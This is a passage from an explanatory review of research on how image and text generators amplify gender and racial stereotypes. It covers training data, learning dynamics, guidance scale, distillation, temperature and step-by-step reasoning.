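Some of the remaining amplification may come from Stable Diffusion's text encoder, which is part of CLIP. OpenAI trained CLIP on data it hasn't released, so nobody outside the company can check which associations the encoder learned from it. Captions can also hint at gender without stating it, for example by mentioning a beard, and the corrections remove only some of these hints. The comparison uses the whole system's output, so it can't separate what the network learned from what the sampling procedure added.

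The test with original captions has a weakness too. The model was trained on those exact captions and their images and may have memorised some, which makes faithful copying easier than with a new prompt. Seshadri and colleagues therefore treat the 0.68 points as a lower bound. They also note that Friedrich and colleagues reported amplification in Stable Diffusion in 2023, using training images selected for their similarity to the prompt, regardless of their captions.

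Seshadri and colleagues chose the two versions of Stable Diffusion, both from 2022, because their training data are public. Newer models often learn from captions written by another model, and these may mention gender more or less often than captions written by people, so the caption effect could be much larger or smaller today.

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) looked beyond occupations. The researchers ran a person detector over an earlier version of LAION with about 400 million images and labelled the apparent gender of nearly 200 million people. They counted how often women and men appeared in images whose captions mentioned particular social categories. A straight-line fit to these counts predicted 60 to 70% of the gender bias in Stable Diffusion and CLIP models trained on the collection.

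This ties the models' associations closely to their data, but it doesn't show that the associations are equally strong in both. A straight line would fit just as well if a model doubled every gap. The variation that the fit doesn't explain could come from less direct associations in the data, from labelling errors or from the models themselves.

### Can learning itself exaggerate an association?

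Hall and colleagues tested this under controlled conditions with models that classify images. They took standard collections of small pictures of things such as clothes and animals, and randomly split the categories into two classes that the model had to tell apart. They then created two artificial groups by inverting some of the images, like photographic negatives. In one setting, they inverted 20% of the images in one class and 80% in the other. Inversion has nothing to do with what a picture shows, but it gave the model a clue to the picture's class.

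When inversion partly predicted the class, the models consistently relied on it more than the data justified, and this generally got worse as the bias in the data increased. They could not amplify bias when inversion was unrelated to the class, because there was none, or when it predicted the class perfectly, because the bias was already at its maximum.

Hall and colleagues then varied the networks' capacity, meaning how complex a pattern they can learn, by changing the number of layers (from 8 to 110), their width and the strength of a penalty on large parameters. Amplification was lowest at medium capacity. The researchers suspect that small networks depend on whatever is easiest to detect, which here was inversion, while large ones can detect both the object and the inversion and use the inversion to make their predictions more confident. The penalty that minimised amplification was nearly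 three times as strong as the one that gave the highest accuracy, so tuning a model for accuracy doesn't necessarily find the best setting for bias.

Amplification was also greater with a medium-sized training set than with a very small or a large one. More data lets a model estimate the true association more accurately, which probably explains why amplification was lower with the large set. With very little data, a model may not learn the association well enough to exaggerate it.

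Amplification was much stronger early in training. The networks quickly became accurate on images that fitted the bias but improved slowly on the exceptions. To find out why, Hall and colleagues swapped the two tasks, so that the network had to detect inversion and the object in the picture served as the group. After the swap, the bias early in training was weaker in the predictions than in the data.

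In another experiment, Hall and colleagues overlaid two pictures, one that determined the class and one that determined the group, and varied how visible each was. Amplification appeared only when the group picture was clearly easier to see. This suggests that a classifier amplifies a bias mainly when the group is easier to recognise than the class it has to predict. In photographs of people at work, gender may often be easier to recognise than the job. However, all the experiments used artificial groups and tasks with two possible answers.

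### Two theories of amplification in training

Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, approach the question mathematically. They analyse ridge regression, a method that predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs and penalises large weights. They ask whether a model trained on two groups together has a larger gap in accuracy between them than two models trained on one group each. Their measure is

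*ADD* = |*R*₂(*f*) − *R*₁(*f*)| / |*R*₂(*f*₂) − *R*₁(*f*₁)|

where *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the expected errors on groups 1 and 2, *f* is the shared model, and *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the separate ones. If the separate models' errors differ by 2 units and the shared model's errors by 3, *ADD* is 1.5. Anything above 1 is amplification.

The central result, a formula for these errors, predicts that *ADD* can exceed 1 even when the two groups are the same size and the data contain no misleading correlations. When input features and model parameters each outnumber the training examples, *ADD* levels off above 1 as the model grows. Collecting equal numbers of examples from each group therefore doesn't guarantee equal treatment.

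Training one model on both groups can also narrow the gap in their error rates. Subramonian and colleagues trained image classifiers on handwritten digits coloured red or green at random, with wrong labels on 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones. As their theory had predicted, a network trained on both colours had similar error rates for each, while the error rates of separate networks differed much more. The more accurate labels on the red digits presumably helped the shared network with the green ones.

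*ADD* compares error rates, while *A* compares proportions. An image generator could produce the right share of female engineers but draw them less well than male ones, and only a comparison of error rates would detect the problem.

*When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of why models learn the majority first. It splits the loss into two parts, *L* = *L*₁ + *L*₀, where *L*₁ comes from the majority's examples and *L*₀ from the minority's. Training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters in the direction that reduces the total loss fastest. If the minority is small, its examples barely affect that direction, so the model learns almost entirely from the majority for most of training.

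They call the parameters that would suit the majority alone a stereotypical predictor, written *θ*₁ here, and the ones that take everyone into account a representative predictor, *θ*. Their main theorem states that, under certain conditions, the two come in pairs and that

‖*θ*₁ − *θ*‖ ≤ 4*τ*/*δ*

The left side is the distance between the two sets of parameters. On the right, *τ* is a limit on how strongly the minority's examples can affect training, and *δ* is the minimum curvature of the majority's loss around its solutions. When the minority is small, *τ* is small, so the two solutions are close together. The total loss therefore looks nearly flat by the time the model reaches the stereotypical solution, and the remaining steps are tiny. A developer watching the loss might reasonably stop training at that point.

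Bachoc and colleagues also calculate that, starting from the stereotypical solution, a model needs at least (1/Λ) log(1/*ε*) more training time to reduce its distance from the representative solution to a fraction *ε* of its starting value, where Λ is the maximum curvature of the total loss. In a toy example, a model has a single parameter *x*, the majority's loss is *x*²/2, and the minority's is 0.01(*x* − *c*)²/2. The majority's best value is 0 and the best overall value is about 0.0099*c*. With a typical small step size and a start at −2*c*, gradient descent needs about 525 steps to reach 0 and then about 450 more to cover 99% of the tiny distance that remains.

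Their experiments show similar delays in real networks. In one, they took a standard set of images in ten categories and cut one category from 5,000 pictures to 50. A medium-sized network got almost none of that category right for about the first 60 passes through the data. It took nearly four times as long to reach 90% accuracy on the small category as on the data as a whole. Larger networks had shorter delays relative to their total training time, and the delay vanished when the researchers kept 80% of the category's pictures. In US census data, where women with high incomes were 3% of the training examples, reaching 90% accuracy for them took about five times as long as reaching it overall.

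Bachoc and colleagues recommend longer training and larger networks, while Subramonian and colleagues find that longer training increases amplification in models with more parameters than training examples. The two theories don't necessarily contradict each other, because one measures how well a model has learned the minority and the other compares gaps in error. Bachoc and colleagues also warn that very large networks can learn misleading correlations. In Hall's experiments, amplification fell for most of the training and then rose slightly at the end, so there may be no single rule for every model.

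### From classifiers to generators

All three studies concern models that predict a label or a number. Some of their findings may not apply to generators, which sample their outputs instead of always giving the same answer to the same input.

The idea that a model learns the majority first is the most likely to carry over to diffusion models. Bachoc and colleagues' mathematics applies to any sufficiently smooth loss that splits into a large part and a small one. A diffusion model's loss is an average over training images, so it splits in the same way. If women are a small share of the engineers in the data, a model whose training ends too soon could plausibly produce an even smaller share. Nobody has shown that this happened in Stable Diffusion or any commercial system.

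*The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics of Diffusion Models* (2026) offers some evidence from theory and from experiments with small diffusion models trained on small pictures of clothing. It finds that a model can learn different classes at different stages of training, so a stopping point that suits one class may be too early for another, or so late that the model has begun to memorise it. When the classes are strongly imbalanced, pictures from a rare class also become recognisable later in the generation process. But the paper is about unequal quality and memorisation, and a model can have those problems even if its outputs keep the proportions of its training data.

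*When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?* (2026) found that some classes came out too often and others too rarely. The paper attributes an imbalance of roughly 10 to 15% to the trained network itself. Generating the images in only 256 steps about doubled that imbalance. The same classes were too common or too rare whatever the number of steps, which suggests that the network is a source of the imbalance. The paper also cites two 2023 studies that reported gender and racial skews in diffusion models trained on balanced sets of faces.

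These models have no prompts, so a mismatch between captions and prompts can't explain the skews. The skews show that a diffusion model doesn't always copy the proportions in its data, but random errors could also cause this. Amplification requires the errors to favour groups that are already common. The generators that Zhang and colleagues trained on celebrity photographs shifted the proportions of clear-cut attributes by less than one percentage point on average, so the effect of learning alone may often be small.

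Better evidence would come from recording the outputs of large generative models at each stage of training. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI researchers too often wait until a model is finished, then patch the behaviour they dislike without asking how it developed. They think fairness research is further behind in this respect than research on how models memorise their data.

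### Tracing a language model's associations to its text

A few language model developers release their full training corpus, which makes a comparison like Seshadri's possible for text. In *How Far Can Bias Go?* (2024), Thaler, Köksal and colleagues used OLMo 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and its training corpus Dolma, which contains about three trillion words and word fragments. For each of 220 occupations, they retrieved 100,000 documents and counted gendered words, such as "she" or "uncle", in sentences that mentioned the occupation. By this count, only 28 occupations leaned female.

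They then gave the model 23 openings for each occupation, such as "On a typical day, the engineer", and collected its continuations. Across this model and two later versions, they collected over three million texts. They counted a text as male or female only if all its gendered words belonged to one gender, and discarded the rest.

The base model, trained only to continue text, reproduced the corpus's pattern closely but made women rarer still. The average occupation was 25 points from an even gender split in Dolma and 35 points in the model's texts. This gives an average *A* of about 10, not far from the uncorrected 12.57 for Stable Diffusion. Changing the sampling settings made little difference. One of the four settings drew words directly from the model's learned probabilities, so the sampling settings can't fully explain the amplification.

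The comparison has weaknesses similar to those Seshadri and colleagues found for images. Thaler and colleagues didn't match the sentences in the corpus to the openings they gave the model. They also counted individual words in the corpus but whole texts in the output. A sentence such as "he thanked the nurse" adds to the male count for nurses even though "he" isn't the nurse. Such errors could make the corpus look more balanced than it is and so inflate the apparent amplification. No one seems to have repeated the analysis with closely matched sentences.

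The results also look more like a general shift towards men than an exaggeration of each stereotype. Women's share fell by about 16 points in farming, fishing and forestry and by 14 points in installation and repair, which exaggerates a male stereotype. But it also fell by nearly 6 points in personal care and service, which leans female in Dolma, bringing that sector closer to an even split. Because so few occupations lean female in the corpus, a uniform shift towards men is enough to raise the average.

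Once the model was trained to follow instructions, it overrepresented women in most occupations, whereas Dolma underrepresents them. On the measure *A*, this version, OLMo 7B Instruct, the most heavily trained, would still look like a perfect copy, because both it and Dolma were 25 points from an even split on average. But the traditionally male jobs gained fewer women than others did.

Thaler and colleagues suggest that the examples used in this later training may explain the change, since they were more balanced than Dolma. In one of the two datasets, 39% of the gendered words near occupations were female.

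Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, tested the same idea on a newer model, OLMo 3, and found that it didn't hold. They had the model write short life stories about people in 15 occupations without stating their gender. After the first stage of instruction training, the odds that the character was a woman were 2.31 times as high as in the base model, enough to turn an even chance into 70%. Yet female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones in that stage's training examples, and the examples that mentioned the 15 occupations mostly associated them with men. If the model had simply copied those associations, its characters should have become more likely to be men. The ranking of occupations changed less than the overall balance, and carpenters and mechanics were still the least likely to be women.

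## How does sampling an image strengthen a learned association?

Who appears in a model's pictures depends partly on how the software samples from the model. Two important settings are the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt shapes the picture, and the number of denoising steps. Changing either can change the share of women or men without retraining. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* that Seshadri and colleagues measured Stable Diffusion at a fixed guidance scale. Guidance could therefore account for some of the amplification that Seshadri and colleagues still found after correcting for captions.

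### How guidance works

Most text-to-image models use a technique called classifier-free guidance. At every denoising step, the program runs the network twice on the same noisy image, once with the user's prompt and once with a blank one, known as the null prompt. Each run produces an estimate of the noise in the image, and the difference between the two estimates reflects what the prompt changes. The program multiplies this difference by the guidance scale, *w*, and adds the result to the blank estimate:

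guided estimate = *ε*(blank) + *w* × [*ε*(prompt) − *ε*(blank)]

Suppose that, for one pixel, the blank estimate is 0.2 and the prompt estimate is 0.3. With a guidance scale of 4, the guided estimate is 0.2 + 4 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.6, which the program then uses to denoise the image.

At *w* = 0 the prompt has no effect. At *w* = 1 the blank estimates cancel out, leaving the ordinary prompt estimate. Higher values overshoot that estimate, which usually makes pictures sharper and closer to the prompt but less varied. The default is 7.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 7.0 for Stable Diffusion 3 and 4.0 for the version of FLUX.2 that Kim and colleagues tested.

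The name comes from an older method, which *Perception-Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling* (2026) traces to Dhariwal and Nichol. They trained a separate classifier to estimate how well a noisy image matched the prompt and used it to steer sampling. Ho and Salimans later removed the classifier, because the difference between the two noise estimates contains the same information. The network can handle a blank prompt because developers randomly remove some captions during training.

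Researchers number the guidance scale in two ways. In the formula above, *w* = 1 means no extra guidance. Roos and colleagues use 0 for this, so a scale of 3 in their paper is *w* = 4 here.

### A worked example

In theory, guidance changes the distribution that the model samples from. If *x* is an image and *y* is the prompt, the idealised target is

*p*_w(*x* | *y*) ∝ *p*(*x*) *p*(*y* | *x*)^*w*

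Here *p*(*x*) is the probability of the image under a blank prompt, and *p*(*y* | *x*) measures how well the image fits the prompt. At *w* = 1, this is Bayes' rule, and the target is the distribution the model learned for the prompt. When *w* is above 1, the exponent gives extra weight to the images that fit best.

Suppose that a model produces men and women equally often with a blank prompt, and that pictures of men fit the prompt "engineer" three times as well as pictures of women. At *w* = 1, men outnumber women by three to one, or 75% of the pictures. With the same model, the ratio rises to 3² = 9 to one (90% men) at *w* = 2 and 27 to one (96.4%) at *w* = 3. At Stable Diffusion's default of *w* = 7.5, only about one picture in 3,800 would show a woman.

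Real models fall well short of this. About a tenth of the engineers' faces in Seshadri's study of Stable Diffusion 1.5 were women.

### Why real shifts are smaller

The example treats all pictures of men as fitting the prompt equally well, and does the same for pictures of women. In practice, fit varies within each group. A woman in a hard hat holding a blueprint may fit "engineer" better than a man on a sofa, and guidance would then favour her picture.

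Kim and colleagues derive a general rule for the ratio between two groups in the generated pictures. It multiplies the groups' ratio under the blank prompt by the ratio of their average fits, with each picture's fit raised to the power *w* before averaging. The table applies the rule to three imaginary models. In all three, the blank prompt gives equal numbers of men and women, and men's pictures fit "engineer" three times as well as women's on average.

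| Guidance scale | Equal fit within each group | Fit varies within each group | Every picture fits fully or not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% men | 75% men | 75% men |
| 2 | 90% men | 82% men | 75% men |
| 3 | 96.4% men | 83% men | 75% men |

In the middle case, every picture has a fit of either 0.9 or 0.1. The fit is 0.9 for 62.5% of the men's pictures and 12.5% of the women's, so the averages are 0.6 and 0.2. As guidance increases, the poorly fitting pictures disappear from both groups. The remaining pictures all fit equally well, so the share of men levels off at just over 83%. In the last column, the fit is always 1 or 0, and raising it to a power doesn't change it.

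Variation can also increase the shift. If half the men's pictures were at 1.0 and half at 0.2, while all the women's were at 0.2, men would make up 93% of the pictures at *w* = 2 instead of 90%.

Real results also differ from the formula because it describes finished images, while the sampler applies guidance to noisy ones, each of which could still turn into many pictures. *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) shows that the correct weight for a noisy image would be the average of *p*(*y* | *x*)^*w* over those pictures. Guidance in effect averages *p*(*y* | *x*) first and then raises the result to the power *w*.

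If a noisy image is equally likely to become a picture with a fit of 0.9 or 0.1, the correct weight at *w* = 2 is (0.81 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.41. Averaging the fits before squaring gives 0.5² = 0.25. The two methods agree at *w* = 1 but generally differ above it. According to *What does guidance do?* (2024), researchers had already noticed this mismatch, and Bradley and Nakkiran had proved for a simple case that guided sampling does not produce the target distribution.

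In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) worked out, for a simplified setting, what guidance produces instead. They assumed that the images matching a prompt form several clusters, all equally far from a common centre, and that the blank prompt produces one broad cluster around that centre.

Guidance then pushes the clusters away from the centre in proportion to *w*, which exaggerates their distinctive features. It also concentrates the samples around the single image that the sampler would produce if the initial noise were zero everywhere. This is a form of mode collapse, a loss of variety in the outputs, but Pfrommer and colleagues prove that the collapse has a limit.

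They found both effects in large pretrained image models. They didn't measure demographic groups, but if the image at the point of concentration shows a man, this effect could plausibly raise the share of men in a way the simple formula doesn't capture.

### One trained model, different amounts of bias

Roos and colleagues trained diffusion models on data with a known bias, then changed only the sampling settings. In one dataset, Biased MNIST, each handwritten digit has its own background colour, which appears in a chosen share of its pictures. In another, BFFHQ, a set of faces, most young people are women and most old people are men. They measured bias as the share of pictures that follow the usual pairing, such as a young woman or an old man.

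The bias rose with the guidance scale in both datasets. The same model produced pictures that were less biased than the training data at low scales, especially with few denoising steps, and more biased than the training data at high scales.

The digit datasets test amplification better than BFFHQ does. Roos and colleagues describe BFFHQ as 95% biased, and they used that level in one of their experiments on the number of steps. But they list 99.5% for the guidance experiment, where the bias could rise by at most half a percentage point. One digit dataset was 90% biased, which left much more room for an increase.

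Strong guidance can also weaken an association. When Roos and colleagues used ten digits, each linked to one of ten colours, strong guidance amplified the link for the digits 0 to 5, which had pure colours such as red, green and blue. But the colours for 6 to 8, which included orange and rose, appeared too rarely, and grey, the colour for 9, didn't appear at all. The researchers explain that guidance pushes each picture away from the model's average output, and the average of all the colours is grey. They avoided this problem in their main guidance tests by using only two digits and two colours, red and green.

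The number of sampling steps also affected bias. When the training data had ten digits and 90% of the images showed a digit with its usual colour, the model's pictures were less biased than the data if it used few steps and more biased if it used many. In these small models, the number of steps mattered only if the sampler added fresh noise during sampling. That noise had almost no effect at the start, before the background colour had begun to form, or at the end, when only details remained.

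Roos and colleagues generated images with Stable Diffusion 2.1 from the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer", using between 6 and 250 sampling steps. As the number of steps increased, the share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7%, even with a sampler that added no fresh noise. The share of women fell from 5.1% to 1.3%, about a quarter of its highest value. A score for image quality stopped improving early on, while the share of men kept rising.

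This experiment varied the number of steps but not the guidance scale. Roos and colleagues also didn't repeat the caption matching that Seshadri's team had used, so they can't tell whether 98.7% is above or below the figure for lawyers in the training data.

They suggest that taking few steps introduces numerical errors early on, which push some images away from the most common outcomes, and that later steps repair the image quality. If so, images made with many steps more accurately reflect what the model has learned, and using few steps hides some of its bias. But in *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?*, described earlier, using fewer steps made the imbalance between classes worse.

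### Separating the model's bias from the guidance's

Kim and colleagues divide the total bias in a model's outputs into two parts:

total bias = [*Q*(*w*) − *Q*(*w*_ref)] + [*Q*(*w*_ref) − *T*]

*Q*(*w*) is a group's share of the pictures at guidance scale *w*, and *T* is the target share. *w*_ref is a reference scale, which for an ordinary model is 1, where there is no extra guidance. The first bracket is the guidance bias and the second is the model bias. If women make up 40% of the pictures at *w* = 1 and 25% at *w* = 4, and the target is 50%, the total bias at *w* = 4 is −25 percentage points. Guidance accounts for −15 of these and the model for −10.

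The first test used digits coloured red or green. Each digit had a different share of red in the training data, from 20% to 80%. At *w* = 1, the shares in the model's output were within about 2 percentage points of those in the data, and the gap widened as guidance increased. The model had therefore learned the shares almost accurately, and guidance caused most of the amplification in this experiment. About two thirds of the change happened between the two lowest guidance scales, so a study that starts at a typical default scale may miss most of it.

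Kim and colleagues then used the older kind of guidance, which uses a separate classifier, and trained a second classifier on data with the colours reversed. With this classifier, the same diffusion model shifted in the opposite direction, which is strong evidence that the direction of amplification comes from the guidance.

To test images of people, they used 33 occupations and three models: Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.2. They generated 100 images per occupation at each of five guidance scales, repeated this three times, and used CLIP to label gender. On FLUX.2, the difference between the highest and lowest share of women across the five scales averaged 15.9 percentage points. These tests avoid the caption problem from Seshadri's study because they compare the same model and prompt at different scales.

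### Why male majorities grow more often

Kim and colleagues also tested whether guidance increased the share of images showing the gender that holds the real-world majority in each occupation. They used four prompts for each of 25 occupations with US workforce figures, giving 52 combinations for mostly male occupations and 48 for mostly female ones. On FLUX.2, raising the guidance scale increased the majority's share in 50 of the 52 male cases (96.2%) but only 19 of the 48 female ones (39.6%). The average increase in those cases was 18.2 percentage points for male occupations and 13.1 for female ones. The gap was smaller on Stable Diffusion 3, where the majority's share rose in 75.0% of male cases and 70.8% of female ones.

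Their explanation is that the blank prompt produces more women than men in both models. Guidance subtracts the blank prompt's estimate, so a lean towards women in that estimate pushes the picture towards men. The idealised formula shows how large this effect can be. The table gives the share of women in three imaginary occupations, assuming that the blank prompt produces 60% women.

| Women at *w* = 1 | Women at *w* = 4 |
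|---|---|
| 30% | 1% |
| 55% | 40% |
| 70% | 90% |

The first and last occupations are equally far from an even split at *w* = 1, but as *w* increases, the first becomes almost entirely male, while the last ends at 10% male. The middle one goes from mostly female to mostly male. Only occupations that start above the blank prompt's 60% women become more female.

Kim and colleagues found a similar dividing line in the real models. Guidance tended to increase the share of women only in occupations where that share already exceeded about 61% on Stable Diffusion 3 and 63% on FLUX.2. When they changed the blank prompt to lean less female, the dividing lines fell to 52% and 50%. The shifts above and below the line also became closer in size, with the difference shrinking from 3.8 points to 0.3 on Stable Diffusion 3 and from 8.2 to 4.7 on FLUX.2.

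This is better evidence than a correlation because they changed the blank prompt and observed the predicted result, though more than half of FLUX.2's gap remained. The finding could help explain why image models exaggerate male majorities more consistently than female ones, as Girrbach and colleagues found. It may also explain some of the effects of a prompt's wording. If an occupation is close to the dividing line, a small change in wording can move it across, and guidance then pushes it in the opposite direction.

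Nobody outside the companies knows why the blank prompt leans female, because neither model's training data is public. Kim and colleagues speculate that developers may have rebalanced the data or the training process to include more women. If so, an attempt to reduce gender bias made images of some occupations more male at normal guidance scales. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose training data probably leans male, the dividing line was below 50%.

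Stronger guidance didn't always increase the share of the largest racial group. As guidance increased on Stable Diffusion 3, that group gained share from a minority in images of authors but lost share to a minority in images of singers and scientists.

### Keeping the proportions steady

Kim and colleagues propose StayFair, a method that aims to keep each group's share constant across guidance scales. It relies on the condition that the values measuring how well pictures fit the prompt have the same distribution in every group at every noise level.

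Two groups with the same average fit can still become unbalanced as *w* rises. Suppose that men and women are equally common, that every picture of a woman has a fit of 0.5, and that half the pictures of men have a fit of 0.9 and half 0.1. Both averages are 0.5, so the groups are balanced at *w* = 1. At *w* = 2, the averages of the squares are 0.25 for women and 0.41 for men, so men make up 62% of the pictures. If the full distributions of fit match, the averages stay equal at any power, and so do the groups' shares. The proof applies to the idealised target. Kim and colleagues prove the same result for the images that a sampler actually produces, but only under simplified assumptions.

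When guidance uses a separate classifier, StayFair trains that classifier with a penalty for differences between the groups' distributions. Classifier-free guidance has no separate classifier to train, so StayFair adjusts the null prompt instead. It finds the direction from "female" to "male" in the text encoder's lists of numbers, called embeddings, and moves the blank prompt's embedding along it:

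new blank = old blank + *α* × (male − female direction)

A positive *α* makes the blank prompt more male, which pushes the guided pictures towards women. The right value depends on the prompt, so Kim and colleagues generate pictures with several values at different guidance scales and keep the one for which women's share changes least across scales. This reduces guidance bias but doesn't guarantee that the mathematical condition holds.

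The table shows how much groups' shares changed across the guidance scales, in percentage points. For race, it gives the largest total variation distance between any two scales.

| Model and test | Standard guidance | With StayFair |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2, gender in occupations | 15.9 | 8.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, fine-tuned for fairness, gender in occupations | 19.3 | 9.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, race in occupations | 20.2 | 16.0 |
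| Celebrity faces, smiling, gender | 20.6 | 3.5 |
| Celebrity faces, blond hair, gender | 39.2 | 12.4 |

The two celebrity tests used a separate classifier, and the others used classifier-free guidance. Image quality and the match with the prompt stayed about the same on FLUX.2. The second row shows that even a model fine-tuned for balance can drift out of balance when the guidance scale changes, because researchers usually fine-tune at only one scale.

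StayFair leaves the model's own bias in place. On FLUX.2, at the guidance scale where each occupation was most skewed, the share of women was on average 44.3 percentage points from an even split with standard guidance and 36.0 points with StayFair. At 36 points, the less common gender still appears in only 14% of the pictures. Guidance moves some occupations closer to an even split, and holding their proportions steady would prevent that improvement.

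The search for *α* requires many pictures for each prompt. Kim and colleagues also tested a version that generates only ten and looks up a suitable value in a table built from other prompts. On Stable Diffusion 3, this version reduced the average range from 9.9 points to 8.6, while the full search reduced it to 7.8. A poor estimate could make the bias worse.

Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) independently tested StayFair on Stable Diffusion 1.5 in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They used CLIP to score how masculine each person looked, from 0 to 1, and required the average to stay within 0.10 of 0.5 at every guidance scale. To save computing time, they trained a small model to predict the scores and based their verdicts on its predictions.

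StayFair reduced the estimated largest deviation from 0.37–0.47 to 0.16–0.26 for pictures of a lawyer, but only from 0.41–0.51 to 0.34–0.44 for pictures of a librarian, which leaned female. Both prompts still failed the test. Results for a scientist were close to even and inconclusive with or without StayFair. The difference between the lawyer and librarian results suggests that guidance contributes much more to some stereotypes than to others.

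### Models distilled for speed

Many fast image generators are distilled models, trained to imitate a slower model in fewer steps, often four instead of about 30. *DefaultShift* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 fast models with the slower ones they replace, mainly on details that the prompt left open, such as the colour of a car.

The researchers measured differences in colour using the total variation distance, which Mucher and colleagues applied to race, and adjusted it for random variation between samples. The differences ranged from 0.054 to 0.303, or roughly 5 to 30 images in every hundred. Two fast versions of the image model SDXL, Turbo and DMD2, produced fewer grey objects and more warm-coloured ones, while a fast version of FLUX did the opposite. When prompts named a colour, the differences shrank by 74 to 90% in the five models tested this way.

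A smaller test covered gender, with 64 images for each of 32 occupations. Yin and colleagues calculated how much more gender bias each fast model showed than its slower counterpart.

| Fast model | Change in gender bias | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL Turbo | +0.070 | 0.035 to 0.113 |
| SDXL LCM | +0.001 | −0.030 to 0.036 |
| SDXL Lightning | +0.001 | −0.031 to 0.039 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 LCM | −0.026 | −0.048 to −0.003 |

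Only Turbo clearly increased the bias, and the fast version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 slightly reduced it, so distillation doesn't have a consistent effect on gender stereotypes. Turbo also changed the mix of skin tones the most. The baseline is the slower model, which may itself be biased. Yin and colleagues warn that their results don't establish broad bias amplification.

Distillation can have an effect similar to strong guidance. DMD2's colour changes closely matched those from raising SDXL's guidance scale to about 15, three times the researchers' setting for the original model. DMD2 runs with guidance turned off, so users can't undo such a change by lowering the scale. Turbo's colour changes didn't resemble stronger guidance, so its increase in gender bias may have another cause. Yin and colleagues don't report gender results for DMD2, where built-in guidance would be most likely to strengthen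 a stereotype.

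## How do preference training and word-by-word sampling strengthen it in text?

A language model's temperature setting can strengthen an association much as an image model's guidance scale does. The temperature, *t*, changes the probabilities of the possible next words before the program picks one:

new *p*(word) = *p*(word)^(1/*t*) / Σ *p*(each word)^(1/*t*)

The sum covers all possible words, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a model is writing a story about an engineer and the next word is a pronoun, with a probability of 75% for "he" and 25% for "she". A temperature of 1 leaves these probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the exponent is 2, so the program compares 0.75² = 0.5625 with 0.25² = 0.0625, a ratio of nine to one, and "he" appears 90% of the time. At 0.2 it appears 99.6% of the time, and at 0 it always appears. Temperatures above 1 narrow the gap, and at 2 "he" appears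 63% of the time.

A user who lowers the temperature to get more predictable text can therefore also get more male engineers. In practice the effect may be small. Thaler and colleagues found that sampling settings made little difference to gender in stories about occupations, and Finkley and colleagues found the same for temperature in stories about animals.

### An early word shapes the rest

Each word influences the ones after it, so an early "he" can also make traits associated with men in the training data more likely to appear. Suppose the same model describes 60% of its male engineers as ambitious and 40% as caring, but 30% of its female engineers as ambitious and 70% as caring. The table shows how often each combination of gender and trait appears if temperature affects both choices.

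| Character | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious man | 45% | 62% |
| Caring man | 30% | 28% |
| Ambitious woman | 7.5% | 1.5% |
| Caring woman | 17.5% | 8.5% |

The lower temperature makes women rarer and strengthens the link between gender and ambition. The gap between the shares of men and women who are ambitious grows from 30 percentage points to 54. At a temperature of 1, each combination of gender and trait appears exactly as often as the model has learned, so word-by-word writing continues a stereotype within a story but doesn't make it more common across stories.

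A model could still strengthen an association within a long text if its own earlier words influenced it too much. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) repeated the sentence "Answer is A" in the text given to a small LLaMA model and found that the probability of "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1.

They also kept just two words the same in each repeated sentence and replaced the others at random. After several repetitions, the first word raised the probability of the second from about 0 to 0.4 if the two were adjacent, and to about 0.2 if other words stood between them. The effect was stronger in larger models.

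By analogy, if a story keeps pairing "nurse" with "she", the pairing should become more likely later in the story. But Yan and colleagues used generic sentences and strings of random words, and they inserted the repetitions themselves. They also found that the more often a word has already appeared in Wikipedia text, the more likely it is to recur, so the models may largely be reproducing a feature of ordinary writing.

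### Does visible reasoning strengthen stereotypes?

Many newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these steps influence the answer just as earlier words influence later ones. *Self-Debias* (2026) warns of a self-reinforcing loop in which a model makes a stereotyped assumption early and then justifies it in later steps. Experimental results are mixed.

*Evaluating Social Biases in LLM Reasoning* (Wu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) used BBQ, a test with questions about social groups. In one question, a Muslim and a Mormon flee a crime scene before a bomb explodes, and the model has to say who probably planted it. The right answer is that there isn't enough information. One reasoning model began to reason that way, then brought up extremism and chose the Muslim.

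GPT-4o rated each reasoning step for bias. On questions about age, wrong answers tended to follow more biased steps. Ordinary models became more accurate when Wu and colleagues gave them the reasoning with the biased steps removed. However, the deleted steps were often those that argued for the wrong answer, so removing them could help whether or not the stereotype had caused the mistake. The two reasoning models were also more accurate overall than their ordinary counterparts on questions that gave too little information to answer, at 90% against 82% for the smaller pair and 95% against 93% for the larger.

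*Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (Pearman, Osborne and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on four sets of questions about gender, with and without the instruction "Let's think step by step". On BBQ, reasoning raised Mistral-7B's share of correct "unknown" answers from 64% to 95%. But the bias score of QwQ, a model trained specifically to reason, rose on all four sets, and on one it doubled from 0.35 to 0.70. A score of 0 means that stereotyped answers and their opposites are equally common.

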